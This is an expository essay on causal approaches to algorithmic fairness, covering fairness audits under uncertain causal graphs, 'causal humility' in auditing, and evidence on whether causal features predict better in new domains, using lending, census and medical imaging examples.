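Errors in the records can also create false arrows. Suppose race influences default only through income, and 5% of high-income borrowers default, compared with 15% of low-income borrowers. A lender records white borrowers' incomes correctly. Of its 1,000 Black borrowers, 400 have high incomes, but the lender records 100 of these as low-income because they earn part of their money from irregular work. Among borrowers recorded as low-income, 15% of white borrowers and 13.6% of Black borrowers will default. An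 algorithm with enough data would draw an arrow from race to default, as if being Black directly made borrowers safer.

Performance reviews raise a similar problem. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that reviews measure the work of some groups less accurately than that of others. The paper discusses reviews as a label, but a firm that uses past reviews to choose its managers is using them as a feature.

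Small flaws in a dataset can be worse together than they look separately. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on Adult to have similar error rates for different groups, then asked how different the true rates might be if up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing. In the worst case, the difference was as large as is mathematically possible. The worst case is seldom the true one, and knowing how the errors arose would narrow the range. But all 14 real decision problems they reviewed had at least one flaw of this general kind.

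### Methods that allow for uncertain graphs

Some recent methods no longer require the analyst to pick one graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* resamples the data many times, runs a discovery algorithm on each sample, lists every graph equivalent to the result, and repeats the fairness audit with each one. With the COMPAS records, 100 samples produced 1,061 graphs. When the researchers specified that race, age and sex come before a person's criminal record, the number fell to 352.

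The researchers tested three models that predicted reoffending without using race. Depending on the model, between 27% and 42% of the white defendants classed as unlikely to reoffend would have been classed as likely to reoffend if they had been Black. Each figure varied by no more than about three percentage points across the 352 graphs.

With Adult, the method at first found little sign of unfairness towards women, but with wide margins of error. After the researchers added a similar time order, it found unfairness with high confidence, even though the algorithm had become less certain about the graph. Background knowledge also had a large effect in a test on invented data. When the researchers specified only that the protected attribute came first, changing that attribute changed about 60% of one model's unfavourable predictions. When they instead forbade an arrow from the attribute to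 one feature, the figure was 0.3%, again with a narrow margin of error. A mistaken restriction could therefore lead an audit to a wrong result that appears precise.

Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, reduces the number of arrows that must be inferred from the data. The analyst sorts the features into groups, and an algorithm looks for arrows between the groups while ignoring those inside them. With 30 features in ten groups, the algorithm considers 45 pairs instead of 435. Several graphs of the groups may still fit the data, and each may require the analyst to hold different features fixed when estimating the effect of race or sex. The method trains a model to keep unfairness low under the least favourable of these possibilities.

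On the Adult census income dataset, Chikahara's model gave a high earner a better score than a low earner 83% of the time, compared with 87% for a model with no fairness constraint. Measured unfairness fell from 0.030 to 0.014. Two earlier methods, which learn causal arrows between single features, both reached 0.015, so most of the gain on this dataset doesn't depend on grouping features. These unfairness measurements assume that a causal graph from earlier research is the true one.

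Each approach allows for one kind of ignorance by assuming that another is absent.

| Approach | What the analyst need not know | What the analyst must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Whether the features share hidden causes | The arrows are right, and each feature is a formula plus noise |
| Rho and colleagues | What the hidden common causes are | FCI and background knowledge have produced the right graph |
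| *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* | Which of many graphs is right | There are no hidden common causes, and the sample is not a selected one |
| Chikahara | The arrows inside each group, and some of those between groups | There are no hidden common causes, and the arrows between groups form no loops |

The Adult dataset does not meet the assumption about the sample in the third row, and income probably shares hidden causes with education or marriage. Even if hundreds of graphs agree, their agreement is weak evidence if they all rely on the same false assumption.

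Lenders can therefore follow the rule to use causal features when they know from outside the data how a feature affects repayment, as they do with income. With a feature such as an address or a shopping habit, they will often have to guess, which makes the rule less practical.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Zanna and colleagues propose that a claim about fairness should carry only as much authority as its causal evidence supports, a principle they call causal humility. They say auditors should state the assumptions and omissions that could change their result, let others challenge it with plausible alternatives, and be willing to report that a question is unresolved. An institution's actions should also reflect how strong the evidence is.

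An auditor would fill in a "Causal Card" for each claim, classifying it as stable, sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved. The card for the Adult dataset records that no protected attribute had a fully directed path to income in all three graphs. It includes a warning against firmly stating, based on one graph, that discrimination is present or absent.

Some findings would support a stronger statement. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit that ruled a system non-compliant because its estimated harm exceeded a limit of 0.05. The auditors recalculated the estimate assuming hidden causes of different strengths. Even with the strongest one they tried, the lower end of the margin of error was about 0.21. A critic would have to argue that an even stronger hidden cause exists.

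A bank that prefers not to change its model can always use uncertainty about the causal graph as an excuse, and it will usually be right that the graph is uncertain. Zanna and colleagues expect institutions to play down uncertainty when they want a system approved and to stress it when they want to delay a remedy. They argue that uncertainty about serious harm may call for more precaution, and that a failure to prove unfairness should never be used to certify a system as fair. This is sensible, but the card does not enforce these principles, and they have not yet tested how auditors or managers would use it.

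A rule about who bears the burden of proof would help more. If audits followed Title VII, which makes employers justify tests that cause disparities, an unresolved graph would count against the organisation that chose the model rather than the people it turned down. Some remedies don't depend on the graph. A lender can start asking applicants about their savings, or drop ZIP codes if they barely improve its predictions, without knowing whether address influences wealth or the reverse.

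## Sixteen prediction tasks: do causal features hold up in new places

Many computer scientists recommend causal features on practical grounds. They argue that causes keep predicting the target when circumstances change, while correlates may not. If they are right, a lender expanding into a new city has a self-interested reason to use the causal features that fairness is supposed to demand.

Suppose half the borrowers in each of two cities have savings. In city A, 80% of the savers and 20% of the other borrowers live in the centre. In city B, 20% of the savers and 80% of the others do.

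| Default rate | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with savings | 5% | 5% |
| Borrowers without savings | 15% | 15% |
| Residents of the centre | 7% | 13% |
| Residents of the outskirts | 13% | 7% |

A lender that learned in city A to trust residents of the centre would prefer the riskier applicants in city B, while one that looked at savings would do equally well in both.

The theory behind this example assumes that the process producing the target is stable. If C stands for all the direct causes of a target Y, and that process works in the same way in both cities, then:

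P(Y | C) in city A = P(Y | C) in city B

In 2016 Jonas Peters and colleagues used this equation in reverse to search for causes, with a method called invariant causal prediction. As *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) explains, the method tries every set of features and keeps the sets whose relation to the target is the same in every place that supplied data. It returns only the features that all of these sets share. In practice it often returns few causes or none, because the places don't differ enough or because something unrecorded affects the target. It would return nothing for cities A and B. Both have an overall default rate of 10%, so a predictor with no features is also stable. If city B had fewer savers, the method could identify savings as a cause.

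Trying every set of features is impossible for images, which have thousands of them. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to summarise each case so that the same rule for predicting from the summary works best in every place. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour was a misleading clue. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simplified version of this test, in which colour matched the right answer 98% of the time in training and 2% afterwards. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from about 99% to 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%.

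The researchers built that reversal into the data, however. It does not tell a lender how often real correlates change direction.

### The tasks and their causal features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied this question using 16 real prediction tasks about health, work, education, benefits and voting. Each dataset covers several domains, such as regions, racial groups or types of health insurance. They trained models on some domains, then tested them on those domains and on one they had held back.

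The researchers called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences the feature. A larger set, "arguably causal", added features that might influence the target and features that could both influence the target and be influenced by it. They based these choices on published research and consulted a doctor about the intensive-care data.

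| | Income task | Diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whether an employed adult earns more than $56,000 | Whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis |
| Training domain | Other regions of the United States | White respondents |
| New domain | New England | Respondents of other races |
| Causal features | Age, sex, race and place of birth | Education, past smoking, sex and marital status |
| Arguably causal features, including the causal ones | 15 | 17 |
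| All features | 23 | 25 |

A strict causal rule can be awkward to apply, as the income task shows. Three of the task's four causal features are protected attributes, including race and sex. Schooling and occupation are only arguably causal, because people need money to pay for college and may choose their work according to their other income. A designer who followed the rule strictly would therefore ignore schooling and occupation and predict income mostly from protected attributes.

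### More features, better predictions

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training domain and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features did worst. In seven tasks, the causal features were so uninformative that models using only them did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

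The choice of features mattered more for some tasks than for others. Nastl and Hardt plotted their best models' accuracy for each set of features. For income, accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% to 80%. For diabetes, it ranged only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, so the features used made little difference by this measure. Accuracy can mislead when most people have the same outcome, but the findings also held under a version of accuracy that gives each outcome equal weight.

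Using causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy in a new domain either. In seven tasks, the models that used every feature lost significantly less accuracy. Causal features led to a smaller loss only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model simply predicted the most common outcome.

Adding effects of the target to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that included such effects. Examples are high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause, and hours worked in the past year, which unemployment reduces. On their own, however, these effects predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

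Part of the gap arises because the causal sets are small, and a model with four facts about each person usually predicts less accurately than one with 23. The comparison is still fair to causal features, since a lender that adopted the rule would lose the same facts.

Methods designed to find causes or stable relations did no better. Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks and selected causes in one. The PC algorithm, run on 14 tasks, selected causes in four, and FCI did so in one. Both selected high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, which Nastl and Hardt consider backwards. Another algorithm, run on a sample of 1,000 people, selected being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. Invariant risk minimization and four similar methods did not outperform ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where the comparison was possible.

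The researchers may have misclassified some features, so they trained another 460,000 models to check. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these sets predicted better than all the features together. The exception was a task about whether students would answer questions correctly in an online learning tool. Leaving out the skill that each question tested, such as rounding, improved predictions at new schools. But that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception is not evidence for preferring causal features.

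### Unstable causes and stable correlates

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these tasks don't meet the theory's conditions. They looked at how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains in three tasks where causal features did especially badly. In the income task, the relation changed a great deal for race and place of birth, although both were on the causal list, and barely changed for many features outside the list. They infer that the lists were wrong or that unrecorded factors influenced both the features and the target.

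They also show when causal features would win. In their simulation, x is a cause, r is a set of correlates, and s sets the direction of the correlation:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

After training with s = 1, the model with every feature predicted better than the model with only x when s was also 1 in the new data, but worse when s was −1.

This explains the results but gives a lender little reason to discard correlates. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their findings were compatible with the theory and cast doubt only on how often its assumptions hold. A lender entering a new city usually can't check those assumptions in advance.

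A true cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which may have improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California. The effect of race on someone's income depends on local employers, schools and laws, so it should also vary between regions, even if race has been correctly classified as a cause.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer a fuller explanation based on unrecorded causes. Extra features help because they carry information about those causes. A lender in city A that doesn't know who has savings, for example, predicts better with addresses, because addresses carry some information about savings. They prove that when unrecorded causes differ between places, good predictions require learning what is particular to each place as well as what is common to all.

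Recorded causes have the same problem. If high earners in city B save less than high earners in city A, salary will predict default differently in the two cities, even though it influences repayment in both. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) makes the general point that a target's recorded causes may have a stable relation to it only if they relate to its unrecorded causes in the same way everywhere.

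This explanation raises a concern about race. In the income task, Nastl and Hardt found that predictions in New England got significantly worse without marital status, household relationships or insurance from an employer. They suggest that such features reveal a person's economic and social circumstances. ZIP codes reveal these circumstances too, which is why lenders find them useful and why people object to their use. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a model that learns local patterns may exploit sensitive or biased information. They limit their recommendation to settings where differences between places carry no such information, so it doesn't apply to lending in segregated cities.

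### When the change is large

Whether a lender should use a correlate depends partly on how often the correlation will reverse. Suppose the lender from city A does not record savings. If it ignores addresses and predicts a 10% risk for everyone, it will be three percentage points off for each part of any city like A or B. If it uses addresses, it will be exactly right about each part of a city like A and six points off in a city like B. The squared error is 9 everywhere if the lender ignores addresses, and 0 or 36 if it uses them. Using addresses therefore gives a lower average squared error if more than three-quarters of new cities resemble A.

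Kostin and colleagues study a similar trade-off in a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. Only one of the two symptoms looks different in patients with another skin tone. The table gives the average squared error in a new population. The shift is how far the symptom that varies with skin tone has moved, relative to its ordinary random variation.

| Size of shift | All features | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom |
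|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that uses every feature predicts better than one that uses only causes until the shift reaches about 2.4. The model that adds the stable symptom is always at least twice as accurate as the causal model, even though a symptom is an effect of the disease. Knowing which features are stable is therefore more useful to a doctor than knowing which are causes.

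A few confirmed cases from the new population can help to choose between the models, but more are needed when the models are similar. Kostin and colleagues prove that halving the difference in their errors roughly doubles the number of cases required. With fewer cases, no method can reliably take advantage of the better model. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large change, when the wrong model's errors are clearly larger.

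Such changes do happen. Nastl and Hardt point to a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. In its data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals had treated them aggressively in intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would classify them as safe to treat at home, and sending them home would make the correlation fail because they would no longer get that care.

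Some recent evidence also favours causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features from old ones. Its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 data to 2018 data. A rival system guided by correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three moves. But CAFE doesn't ban non-causal features, so its success doesn't support a rule that allows only causal ones.

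### Race in chest X-rays

Removing data that correlate with race is harder when the data are images. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although doctors can't. The models could still identify race when the researchers blurred the images or added noise, and differences in body size or disease did not explain the models' accuracy.

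A rule that allows only causes of the disease would be useless here, as with the blood test for kidney function, because everything a doctor looks for in the image is an effect of the disease. Designers have instead tried to stop models from using race as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

In 2024 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested this approach on six collections of chest X-rays and on images of skin and eyes. The models used demographic shortcuts, and removing these narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups on data like the training data. The improvement often disappeared on images from elsewhere, so a hospital can't assume that the model that is fairest on its developer's data will be fairest for its own patients. The models that stayed fairest in new settings tended to encode the least demographic information.

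This result qualifies the findings about the 16 tasks, which concern accuracy. Features correlated with race may help a model stay accurate in new places while making its fairness there less dependable. We can't infer how fair a model will be at a new hospital from its accuracy.

More recent work advises designers to identify what is likely to change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) distinguishes between models that predict a disease from its causes and models that predict it from its symptoms, because the same change can call for different remedies in each case. If a disease is more common at a new hospital but looks the same on an X-ray, staff can keep the model and adjust for the higher rate. If the hospital has a different scanner, the disease may look different in the images. The paper accepts that causal graphs of real hospitals are often wrong or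 incomplete, but argues that even basic causal knowledge is useful.

### Who pays for lost accuracy

The practical argument for causal features is therefore weak for ordinary records about people. Someone who wants lenders to stop using correlational features usually has to argue that using them is wrong and that avoiding this wrong is worth some loss of accuracy.

Particular people bear the loss. Suppose again that the lender in city A has no record of savings for its 1,000 borrowers.

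| Borrowers in city A | True risk | Predicted with addresses | Predicted without addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 savers in the centre | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| 100 savers on the outskirts | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| 100 others in the centre | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| 400 others on the outskirts | 15% | 13% | 10% |

If the lender stops using addresses, the 400 savers in the centre pay more for their loans. The 100 savers on the outskirts pay less, though still too much. If segregation explains why most Black borrowers live on the outskirts, those 100 savers include the people with the strongest complaint against using addresses. But most of the benefit goes to borrowers without savings, whose loans were already priced below their true risk.

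A defender of the causal rule can accept this and still argue that residents of the centre have no right to a discount that depends on where other savers live. Without addresses, the lender overcharges every saver by five points, whereas before it overcharged the 100 savers on the outskirts by eight. This is a reasonable moral argument, but it doesn't depend on causal features predicting better.

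The measured cost can also be misleading if the label is biased, as health costs were for patients' needs and diabetes diagnoses may be.

In medicine, a less accurate model can harm the people the rule is meant to protect. In the diabetes task, models were trained on white respondents and tested on everyone else, so any loss of accuracy affected people of other races. Accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point between sets of features, but a one-point difference would mean 1,000 more wrong predictions among 100,000 patients.
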